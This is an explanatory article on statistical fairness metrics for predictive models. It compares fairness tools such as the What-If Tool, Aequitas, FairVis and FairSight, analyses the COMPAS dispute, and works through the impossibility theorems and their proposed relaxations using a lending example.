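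The same thing happens in Wexler and colleagues' own example, which predicts whether people in US census data have high incomes. They adjusted one model until it predicted a high income for 10.6% of men and 10.6% of women. The display then shows false negatives of 18.9% for men and 4.3% for women, which suggests the model missed men more than four times as often. Among people who had high incomes, it missed 64 of 97 men (66%) and 7 of 18 women (39%). That gap is still large, but the ratio is 1.7. The rest of the apparent difference arises because a larger share of the men had high incomes.

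Labels can also mislead. Wexler and colleagues describe the tool's "equal opportunity" setting as requiring similar shares of correct predictions among people the model predicts to be positive, which is the definition of predictive parity, not equal opportunity.

In Aequitas, "statistical parity" means that each group makes up the same share of the people selected. Almost everywhere else, the term means equal selection rates, which Saleiro and colleagues call "impact parity". A lender that approves half of 900 applicants in group A and half of 100 in group B satisfies impact parity but fails Aequitas's statistical parity badly, because 90% of the approved applicants belong to group A. The "statistical parity" results of Aequitas and AIF360 are two different quantities.

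### The 2022 comparison of five interfaces

Before designing FairHIL, Nakao and colleagues compared five existing interfaces. Two of them, Silva and the Fairness Elicitation Interface, are not in the table above. Silva draws a graph of how features seem to cause one another, and its designers meant it for novices as well as data scientists. The Fairness Elicitation Interface is for finding out what people with no technical training consider fair. Its designers focused on predictions of child maltreatment and worked with parents and social workers.

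| What the interface shows | Number of the five | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Data by group | 5 | All |
| Statistical fairness metrics | 4 | All except FairVis |
| Performance metrics | 3 | What-If Tool, FairVis, FairSight |
| How much each feature contributes | 3 | FairVis, FairSight, Fairness Elicitation Interface |
| Similarity between cases | 2 | FairSight, Fairness Elicitation Interface |
| Subgroups | 2 | What-If Tool, Fairness Elicitation Interface |
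| A causal graph | 1 | Silva |

At least one of these counts is too low. Cabrera and colleagues built FairVis specifically to explore subgroups, and Nakao and colleagues list it as doing so in a later table, so the count of interfaces that support this should be three, not two. These figures come from Nakao and colleagues' preprint, and the published version may differ.

It is more debatable whether FairVis shows fairness metrics. It plots each subgroup's rates on a strip, with a line for every subgroup and a mark for the average, but it doesn't calculate the gaps between them. The later table includes FairVis because a false positive rate for each group can be considered a fairness metric, but anyone who thinks a fairness metric must be a comparison would leave it out.

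Designers' descriptions of rival tools are also unreliable. Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the What-If Tool didn't let users explore bias against groups defined by several attributes. Three months later, Wexler and colleagues described using the tool to slice results by any two features, such as sex and race. The tool may have changed in between, but a comparison table based on other people's summaries can easily be out of date or wrong.

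After the corrections, the comparison shows that all five interfaces let users see groups, but only three let them compare a person with similar people. Those three are the two in the similarity row and the What-If Tool, which can find the most similar person with the other outcome. Nakao and colleagues list that search separately. Only Silva draws a causal graph, though FairVis lets users compare two groups' features and form hypotheses about why the model performs differently for them.

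### Why error rates are everywhere

Tools probably display confusion-matrix rates more often than similarity or causal measures because the rates are familiar and take little computation, while the other measures need extra input. The designers' accounts support the points about familiarity and computation. Cabrera and colleagues chose FairVis's ten metrics because they are typically the most common, and all ten come from the same four counts. AIF360 saves the confusion matrix after computing it once so that many metrics can reuse it.

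In the workshops for FairHIL, the data scientists tended to avoid individual fairness, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" Several tools use a formula to measure similarity. FairHIL uses the correlation between two people's features, and FairSight uses the Gower distance, a standard measure for data that mixes numbers and categories.

The What-If Tool measures how different two people are by adding up a distance for each feature. For a numeric feature such as income, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the standard deviation across the dataset. For a category such as citizenship, the distance is zero if the two people match. If they don't, it is the probability that two people picked at random would match.

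Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and 90% of applicants are citizens. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $10,000 are 0.5 apart on income. A citizen and a non-citizen are 0.82 apart on citizenship, since two random applicants would match with probability 0.9² + 0.1². If only half of the applicants were citizens, that distance would fall to 0.5. So members of a smaller minority count as more different from the majority. This is a substantive judgement about fairness, and few users are likely to know that it is built into the tool. Participants in Nakao and colleagues' workshops liked comparing individual applications but couldn't tell how the prototype calculated similarity.

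Causal measures are harder for tools to provide by default. Silva and FairHIL both use algorithms that infer a causal graph from the data, and Nakao and colleagues say domain experts should then check it. A graph can help a loan officer see that age affects the decision through credit history, but computing counterfactual fairness also requires equations for how each variable depends on its causes.

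Computing effort and familiarity don't explain the two oddest gaps in the table. FairVis omits the selection rate, the most familiar measure and the easiest to compute, probably because its designers were thinking about where a model performs badly rather than who gets the loans. The What-If Tool omits calibration, although it already has the scores, true labels and groups needed to compute it, and it uses the scores to plot true and false positive rates at every threshold. Two possible reasons, both guesses, are that calibration gives a whole curve for each group instead of one number, which is awkward to put in a table or colour red, and that many fairness functions take yes-or-no predictions as input, so they can't use the scores.

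### Rankings

Many decisions depend on ranking people rather than comparing each person's score with a fixed threshold. If a programme has 150 places, whether someone gets one also depends on everyone else's scores. Aequitas treats the people at the top of the list (here, the top 150) as positive predictions and everyone else as negative, then computes the usual metrics.

This works poorly when there are very few places. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for a large US city that wanted to choose 150 people, out of about 400,000 with repeated contact with the courts and jails, for extra help to keep them from reoffending. Because the programme was meant to help, they focused on the false omission rate, which here is the share of people left out who went on to reoffend. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and they counted this difference as unfairness in the model.

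But the model selected only 0.055% of the African Americans in the data. When a model leaves out nearly everyone, the false omission rate is nearly the same as the base rate. Even if every African American it selected would otherwise have reoffended, selecting them would have lowered the rate by less than 0.06 percentage points. The gap in false omission rates between the groups therefore comes almost entirely from a difference in recorded reoffending, and selecting a different 150 people could not have closed it. The same report showed that African Americans were twice as likely as white people to be offered help, which is a better measure of what the model did.

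FairSight keeps the order of the list. Its instance-level score compares a person's rank with the ranks of the four people whose features are most similar:

score = 1 − (average difference in rank) / (number of people ranked).

Suppose a lender ranks 200 applicants, and one comes 50th while the four most similar applicants come 40th, 60th, 90th and 130th. Their ranks differ from the applicant's by 10, 10, 40 and 80, an average of 35, so the score is 1 − 35/200 = 0.825. A score of 1 would mean the five had tied. A second version keeps the signs of the differences, so it also shows that this applicant ranked above most of the similar ones. Ahn and Lin average the first version over everyone for an overall score, and over each group to see whether one group's members are ranked less consistently with similar applicants.

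To compare groups, FairSight reports the ratio of their rates of selection into the top k, where the user sets k with a slider. It also has a measure that gives more weight to higher ranks. Each qualified person in the top k adds (n − r)/n to their group's total, where r is the person's rank and n is the number of people ranked. The protected group's total is then divided by the other group's total.

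Suppose a firm ranks ten applicants, five women and five men, and shortlists four who are all qualified. Men come first and second, and women come third and fourth. The men get 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 points and the women get 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The ratio of women's points to men's is 0.76, although the firm shortlisted equal numbers. The gap in points matters if people near the top get the better jobs, but not if all four get the same interview.

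The points are totals rather than averages, so differences in group size distort the ratio. If women were a tenth of the applicants and the firm treated them exactly like men, the ratio would be about 0.11 instead of 1. Ahn and Lin's case study avoids this problem by sampling equal numbers of men and women from a German credit dataset.

Ranking displays can also exaggerate small differences between people. A plain list of ten items with scores between 0.123 and 0.124 would put one of them first and another tenth. FairRankVis, another research interface, puts all ten in one rectangle. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of such interfaces, explains that this keeps nearly identical items from appearing far apart.

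### Text generators

Text generated by a model usually has no true label to compare it with. A request for a job advertisement, for example, has many acceptable answers, so false positives and false negatives have no clear meaning. Generated text may also harm a group it describes, regardless of who requested it, whereas a lending model makes decisions about the applicant.

Tools for language models therefore tend to measure the text itself. AWS's customer notice *Clarify availability change* recommends fmeval, the library behind Clarify's own language-model tests. fmeval tests for toxicity and "prompt stereotyping", along with general qualities such as factual knowledge and robustness to rewording. A toxicity test typically uses another model to rate how offensive each answer is. A common stereotyping test uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, and counts how often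 the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. A model with no bias toward either kind of sentence would do so about half the time.

An overall toxicity rate can hide the gaps between groups that group metrics are meant to find. If 1% of a model's answers are toxic when the request mentions one religion and 5% are toxic when it mentions another, the average across equal numbers of requests is 3%. Reporting the two rates separately would show a gap much like a selection-rate gap, but for toxic answers instead of approvals. This requires sorting the requests by the group they mention, because the group is no longer listed in a person's record.

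Open-source projects have moved in the same direction. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), a study of fairness tools on GitHub, found that activity rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 in two language projects, John Snow Labs' LangTest and Microsoft's SafeNLP. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT and similar systems. Giskard, which also grew in popularity recently, had more GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks or likes) than any other project in the study.

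The older metrics still apply when a language model makes ordinary decisions. If a bank uses one to approve or refuse loan applications, each answer is a yes or a no, so the four counts apply again. A toxicity test would probably not detect a problem if politely worded refusals fell mostly on one group. AWS warns that Amazon Bedrock Evaluations, its managed service for testing language models, does not replace bias detection for predictive models.

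### Which tools are still developed

Mim and colleagues report in their study's abstract that they found 50 open-source projects and that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years. The main text covers 61 projects and classes 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived (made read-only by their owners). In a separate survey, Mim counts 20 of 62 projects as actively maintained. The totals are inconsistent, but about a third of the projects are active in both the main text and the survey.

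These labels are estimates from a classifier that Mim and colleagues trained on 1,003 other GitHub projects. It used features such as the number of contributors and the longest gap between changes. The researchers kept only the top ten results for each search term, which probably favoured better-known projects, so the share of abandoned tools could be even higher. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most stable.

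For most of the individual tools, the evidence runs only to 2024.

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| AIF360 | Active; other developers had made 838 copies of the code to build on |
| Fairlearn | Active, with steady contributions each year; 418 copies |
| Aequitas | Active, but took more than 200 days on average to resolve a reported issue |
| Fairness Indicators | Accepted a high share of the changes that developers proposed |
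| What-If Tool | Also accepted a high share of proposed changes, but interest had declined after an early peak |
| FairSight | Low but consistent activity since 2019 |
| Clarify | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026 |

The most recent change is AWS's closure of Clarify to new customers. Existing customers can still use it, and AWS will keep it secure and available but add no features. AWS's reasoning bears on the value of fairness tools in general, because the company describes the bias metrics as "standardized arithmetic" that teams can reproduce with pandas and scikit-learn, two general-purpose Python libraries.

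Teams can reasonably compute most of these metrics themselves. Anyone with the lender's four counts for each group can compute the selection gap in a line of code, and a team that writes that line will know exactly what the number means. But the result depends on which formula the team chooses. AIF360 and Fairlearn give different results for equalized odds, and in-house versions could easily produce others. AWS tells customers to consult its published formulas so that their results match Clarify's.

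AWS describes Clarify's metrics for trained models as functions of each group's confusion-matrix counts, but one of them, the counterfactual fliptest, also requires every person's features and a method for finding their nearest neighbours. A team that rebuilt only the metrics that can be calculated from those counts would lose Clarify's only test of whether similar people in different groups got the same decision.

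## Why the common criteria cannot all hold

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

COMPAS rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched court records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and reports the four counts for black and white defendants.

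| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again (true positive) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low risk, arrested again (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, not arrested again (true negative) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
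| Precision | 63% | 59% |

A positive prediction is unfavorable here, unlike in the loan example. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

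Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since roughly 60% of the people in each group who received one were arrested again. According to ProPublica, the company called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same false positives by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated higher risk are 45% of the 1,795 who had no new arrest, but 37% of the 2,174 whom it rated higher risk. For white defendants, the two figures are 23% and 41%. A judge sees the rating but not the future, and so needs to know how often a higher-risk rating is wrong. A defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to ask how often people who don't reoffend get that rating.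 The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told ProPublica that a score could look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant.

The two rates are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in its response to Northpointe. It wrote that 45% of black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified, but the correct figure for that group is 37%.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the error rates, but it lowers precision, which Northpointe's defence relied on. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, overall precision would fall from 61% to about 52%.

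Some critics objected to ProPublica's threshold, arguing that only higher scores should count as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked every threshold. Precision was roughly equal for black and white defendants at ProPublica's threshold and every stricter one, but the error rates were unequal throughout.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four research teams, working separately, all concluded that a better score could not satisfy both sides while the groups' rearrest rates differed. Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found conflicts between definitions of fairness by the 1970s.

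### Equal selection against equal error rates

The simplest conflict is between demographic parity and equalized odds. Rearranging the earlier formula for a group's selection rate, where p is the base rate, gives

selection rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × (gap in base rates).

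In the loan example, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the gap between approval rates of 50% and 32%.

The selection gap is zero only if one of the two factors is zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, people who would default are as likely to get a loan as people who would repay, as in a lottery.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the choice with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. A third of its 6,000 applicants with long careers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 younger applicants. The table gives the rate for experienced applicants first and for younger applicants second.

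| Preselection rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than a lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal selection | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

The first rule passes every test in the table, but it rejects 70% of the applicants who would repay. The third equalises both selection rates and true positive rates, but among applicants who would not repay, it approves younger ones far more often than experienced ones.

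The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing profiling that tests whether the people an agency picks out for investigation mirror the population. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, prove that this test is the same as demographic parity, so an agency that enforces it when base rates differ must accept unequal error rates or select at random. They recommend checking the base rates first, but this is hard to do because agencies often rely on demographic parity when they have no true labels from which to calculate a base rate.

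### Equal precision against equal error rates

The COMPAS dispute was about a different pair of criteria, predictive parity and equalized odds. Chouldechova explains it with an identity that links precision (PPV) to the error rates.

Precision determines how many false positives come with each true positive, since FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. In a group of n people, FP is FPR × (1 − p) × n and TP is TPR × p × n. Substituting these and solving for the false positive rate gives

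FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as it is | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| B, as it is | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| B, with precision raised to 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The false positive rates match in the original example only because the lender's lower precision in group B exactly offsets that group's lower odds of repaying. If the lender raises precision in group B to 80% and still approves 80% of the group's good payers (16 of 20), it makes four bad loans there instead of 16, so the group's false positive rate has to fall to 5%.

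A lender cannot have both 80% precision and a 20% false positive rate in group B, which has 20 good payers and 80 defaulters. At 80% precision, the lender makes one bad loan for every four good ones. It can make at most 20 good loans in this group, and therefore at most five bad ones, so its false positive rate is at most 5 out of 80, or 6.25%.

Lowering precision in group A to 50% is no better. To keep approving 40 good payers there, the lender would also have to approve 40 of the 50 defaulters. Its true and false positive rates in group A would both be 80%, so its decisions there would contain no information about who repays.

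The identity also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates follows from the base rates. The odds of a new arrest (arrests divided by non-arrests) were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been 63% higher for black defendants than for white defendants. It was 91% higher. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%), which widened the gap, while its slightly higher precision for black defendants narrowed it. Northpointe was right that equal precision would force a difference in error rates, but the base rates alone did not determine its size.

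Chouldechova also tried the opposite adjustment on the Broward County data, reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. ProPublica reports that precision then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. The 69% is close to the 70% that the identity gives when black defendants have exactly the same error rates as white defendants.

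Predictive parity and equalized odds can sometimes both hold even when base rates differ. If a lender approves no defaulters, its precision is 100% in both groups, however many good payers it rejects, so predictive parity holds. Suppose it approves 25 of the 50 good payers in group A and 10 of the 20 in group B. Equalized odds then holds too, because both groups have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero.

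That lender still fails sufficiency, which also requires equal false omission rates. In group A, 25 of the 75 refused applicants would have repaid (33%), compared with 10 of 90 in group B (11%).

### Equal selection against sufficiency

Everyone who would repay is either among the approved applicants or among the refused ones. If q is the selection rate and FOR is the false omission rate,

base rate = PPV × q + FOR × (1 − q).

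For group A, this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For group B, it is 0.5 × 0.32 + (4/68) × 0.68 = 0.2. Sufficiency requires PPV and FOR to be the same in both groups, and subtracting then gives a mirror image of the formula for the selection gap:

gap in base rates = (PPV − FOR) × (selection gap).

Demographic parity makes the right-hand side zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too. When base rates differ, no predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency, not even a perfect one. A perfect lender satisfies sufficiency, with PPV of 1 and FOR of 0, but its selection gap equals the gap in base rates, which is 30 points in this example.

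Sufficiency can require a much larger selection gap than that. Suppose the lender keeps its decisions in group A, where PPV is 80% and FOR is 20%, and tries to match both figures in group B. The formula becomes 0.30 = 0.60 × selection gap, so the gap must be 50 percentage points. Since the lender approves 50% of group A, it would have to approve nobody in group B.

The next table gives the exact conditions for yes-or-no decisions when base rates differ. Some weaker pairs of criteria can still hold together in each case, because equal opportunity is one of the two requirements of equalized odds, and predictive parity is one of the two requirements of sufficiency.

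| Criteria | Both hold only if | A weaker pair that can hold in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | TPR equals FPR | Demographic parity and equal opportunity: keep group A's decisions; in B, approve 16 good payers and 34 defaulters |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | There are no false positives, or no true positives | Predictive parity and equal opportunity: keep group A's decisions; in B, approve 16 good payers and 4 defaulters |
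| Sufficiency and equalized odds | The decisions are right about everyone, or wrong about everyone | Predictive parity and equalized odds: approve half the good payers in each group and no defaulters |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | Never | Demographic parity and predictive parity: approve 16 good payers and 4 defaulters in each group |

In the last row, the lender approves 20 people in each group, 16 of whom repay. Selection rates and precision are equal across the groups, so a dashboard that displays only those two metrics shows no disparity. But the lender has turned away 34 people in group A who would have repaid, and only four in group B.

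### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before a threshold is applied to them. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The other two, called balance conditions, require groups to have the same average score among people with a positive label and the same average score among people with a negative label. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

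The proof takes two steps. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. Because a calibrated score matches the share of people who repay at every level, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who repay. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p.

Each group has an equation of this kind, and balance requires the same x and y to solve both. In the loan example, the equations are

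Group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so y = 1 − x

Group B: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, so y = 1 − 4x.

Setting 1 − x equal to 1 − 4x gives x = 0 and therefore y = 1. Every defaulter must score 0 and every good payer must score 1, which is perfect prediction. The same happens for any two different base rates, because each equation describes a straight line through the point (0, 1) with a slope that depends only on p, so the two groups' lines cross only there.

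When prediction is imperfect and the two groups default at different rates, the lender cannot meet all three criteria. If the lender keeps the score calibrated and gives good payers the same average score in both groups, the average scores for defaulters must differ.

| Average score of good payers, both groups | Average score of defaulters, group A | Average score of defaulters, group B |
|---|---|---|
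| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Defaulters in group A always score four times as high as defaulters in group B, because the odds of repaying are four times as high in group A. A high score helps a loan applicant, so this favours group A. In COMPAS a high score hurts the defendant, so the same arithmetic disadvantages people who won't reoffend but belong to the group with more recorded reoffending.

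If the base rates are equal, the two lines are identical and the theorem imposes no limit. For example, assigning everyone the shared base rate as their score always meets the three conditions, but that score is useless for choosing between applicants.

The theorem holds however someone arrives at the scores, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid the conflict. Deleting the protected attribute or deliberately using it would not help either. Both cases are covered because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, identical records from two groups can count as two different kinds of record.

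They add that demographic parity, in the form of equal average scores, conflicts with calibration and with the two balance conditions when base rates differ. They omit an exception to the claim about balance. If a lender gives everyone a score of 0.4, the average in both groups is 0.4 among good payers, among defaulters and overall, so balance and equal averages both hold. Smola and Smola correctly state the condition for full independence and separation, which is that a score satisfying both carries no information about the outcome.

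The theorem also requires calibration and balance to apply to the same score, so it does not rule out a calibrated score whose thresholds give equal error rates. Elzayn and Goldin cite Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), who show that the two can be compatible when a designer enforces calibration on the score and equal error rates on the decisions.

### Extensions from 2026

Elzayn and Goldin turned the conflict into an equation that also holds when every criterion fails. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group, they show that

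weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (group A's share of positives − group A's share of negatives).

Miscalibration here is the difference between the groups' true outcomes at a given score, and imbalance is the difference between their average scores at a given outcome. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, the budget must be zero, so either the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

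They also give a version for yes-or-no decisions, which treats each decision as a score equal to the overall share of people given that decision who would repay. In the loan example, 56 of the 82 approved applicants repay, so an approval counts as a score of 0.683. Of the 118 refused applicants, 14 would have repaid, so a refusal counts as 0.119. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.150. Group A contains 71% of the good payers and 38% of the defaulters, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying this difference by the mean squared error gives a budget of about 0.050.

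| Gap between groups A and B | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| False omission rate | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| True and false positive rates | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.050 |

(The contributions are rounded.) The lender's error rates are equal, so gaps in precision and false omission rates account for its whole budget. With the same budget, reducing the total of those two contributions would make the error rates unequal. Better predictions would reduce the budget. But the equation keeps the signs of the gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel, and a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

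Elzayn and Goldin's second finding is that the theorem depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose a lender wants to predict what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender knows only whether a borrower will repay more than half, and it predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for those who won't. One group makes up 90% of the borrowers who will repay more than half and 10% of the rest, so its members repay 70% of a loan on average, compared with 30% for the other group.

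This score is calibrated within groups, because once the lender knows which half a borrower is in, also knowing the borrower's group doesn't help predict repayment. It is also balanced, because two people who repay the same share always get the same score. But it isn't perfect, because a borrower who repays 51% gets the same score as one who repays 99%.

The example is contrived, because the lender's only information is a coarse version of the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict returns when two conditions hold. One group's share of borrowers must move in a single direction as the outcome rises, and the average prediction must never change by more than the outcome does. The example's score breaks the second condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 when repayment passes one half.

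Smola and Smola argue more broadly that satisfying a finite list of criteria is never enough to show that a model is fair. In their framework, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's data across two groups. A finite list covers only finitely many averages, so the groups can match on all of them and still differ on another.

For example, suppose half of each group has a high income and half has a degree. In group A, the same people have both, while in group B, nobody has both. A lender that approves people with high incomes approves 50% of each group, and so does a lender that approves people with degrees. A lender that requires both approves 50% of group A and none of group B. Unlike the other conflicts, this one can arise when base rates are equal.

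The result is a useful warning against treating several passed tests as proof of fairness, but its standard is very high, because any statistical difference between the groups counts as possible unfairness, even one that no decision uses and nobody would object to. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a limited class of criteria needs fewer checks. For example, ten checks are enough to cover all weighted sums of ten recorded features.

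The conflict between independence and separation also limits a popular remedy, which is to transform the data so that any model trained on them will be fair. If base rates differ and the transformed features satisfy both criteria exactly, the features contain no information about the outcome, whatever method was used to transform the data.

### What the theorems do not show

*Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* notes that people often call these results the "Impossibility Theorem". The name overstates the results, which prove only that certain equalities can't hold together. They don't settle whether fairness requires all of those equalities, so they don't rule out a fair model. For example, if someone thinks a fair credit score only has to mean the same thing for every group, such a score is possible. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to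 resolve the conflict.

The theorems also do not show that COMPAS is unbiased. They show that a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates in Broward County, but the same identity also holds for a badly designed or discriminatory score.

The impossibility results also don't show why base rates differ, or whether the recorded rates are right. The COMPAS label records new arrests rather than new crimes. If police were quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the recorded base rates could differ even if the true rates didn't. A score could then satisfy all the criteria when measured against people's conduct but fail some when measured against arrests.

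The pairwise conflicts and the main theorem for scores concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. However, this second theorem does not show whether a particular lender could keep every gap below, say, five points.

For yes-or-no decisions, the identities are arithmetic on the four counts, so they hold in every test set, even one that is small or has wrong labels. Suppose a dashboard warns whenever selection rates, error rates, precision or false omission rates differ at all between groups. If the groups' base rates differ, it will raise at least one warning about every possible model, including a perfect one.

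## Ways out of the conflict

Designers can set a dashboard to allow small gaps, so that it doesn't have to raise a warning about every model. They can also keep calibration and equalise only one error rate, give each group its own threshold, accept lower accuracy, or decide that fairness doesn't require some of the criteria.

### Allowing small gaps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that few practitioners need exact equality, and that a gap of two, five or even ten percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They start with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. If base rates differ by d, and each of the three measures may differ by up to γ, the share of all combinations of the two error rates that can meet the tolerances is

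4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

In the loan example, d is 0.3, so a tolerance of five points allows 56% of the combinations, and one point allows 13%.

The formula overstates how much room there is, because half of the combinations it counts belong to models that perform worse than random selection. The lender's original model also already equalises all of these measures exactly, and they are not the three that conflicted in the COMPAS case.

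Replacing accuracy with precision makes the problem harder. Bell and colleagues found no formula for this case, so they counted solutions by computer, and found plenty at a five-point tolerance when base rates differed by less than 20 points. The loan example has a gap of 30 points, but it has solutions too, such as this one:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 25 of 50 | 10 of 20 |
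| Defaulters approved | 3 of 50 | 1 of 80 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 1.25% |
| Precision | 89% | 91% |

Every gap is under five points, but the lender now rejects half of the good payers. To keep approving 80% of good payers in both groups, it would have to raise its precision in group A from 80% to just over 90%. A tolerance measured in points also doesn't show that the false positive rate is almost five times as high in group A as in group B.

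For that reason, Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments, requiring each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference group's. A group with 72% precision would pass if the reference group had 90%.

The experiments covered 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute, drawn from Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes screening and a US census survey. For each combination, an optimisation program searched for a list of people to select, 30% of them false positives, that passed the ratio test for both error rates and precision. Such a list existed at every length tested in 15 combinations, at only some lengths in 14, and at none in three. In 12 of the 15 combinations where every length worked, the groups' base rates differed by less than five percentage points.

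| Outcome and groups | Lowest and highest base rate | List lengths that worked (share of people) |
|---|---|---|
| US income, by sex | 36%, 47% | All |
| Ukrainian maths exam, urban and rural | 28%, 40% | 5% to 90% |
| US income, by race | 25%, 45% | 5% to 50% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 45%, 90% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4%, 11% | None |
| German exam, urban and rural | 9%, 27% | None |
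| Taiwanese loans, by education | 11%, 25% | None |

The language exam failed with a gap of six points, while income by sex passed with a gap of 11. This may be because the false positive rate in Chouldechova's identity depends on the odds, p/(1 − p), which differ by a factor of 2.7 in the exam data but only 1.6 in the income data.

The optimisation program chose its lists using the true outcomes, which a lender can't know in advance. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) raise this objection in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* and test what trained models can achieve. Using a model's scores, they searched for the most accurate mixture of group thresholds and random changes that kept gaps between groups in selection rate, both error rates, and precision within 0.05. The table shows average results on COMPAS and on US census income data with five groups. The rows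 for demographic parity alone use another team's method.

| Requirement | Accuracy | Selection gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap | False omission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS, four criteria | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Income, none | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
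| Income, demographic parity | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Income, four criteria | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

So several criteria can nearly hold together on real data, but accuracy fell by seven points on COMPAS and ten on income. A better search would hardly have helped, because even one that used the test labels reached accuracies of only 0.62 and 0.69 from the same scores. The false omission rate, which was not constrained, became much less equal between groups in both datasets.

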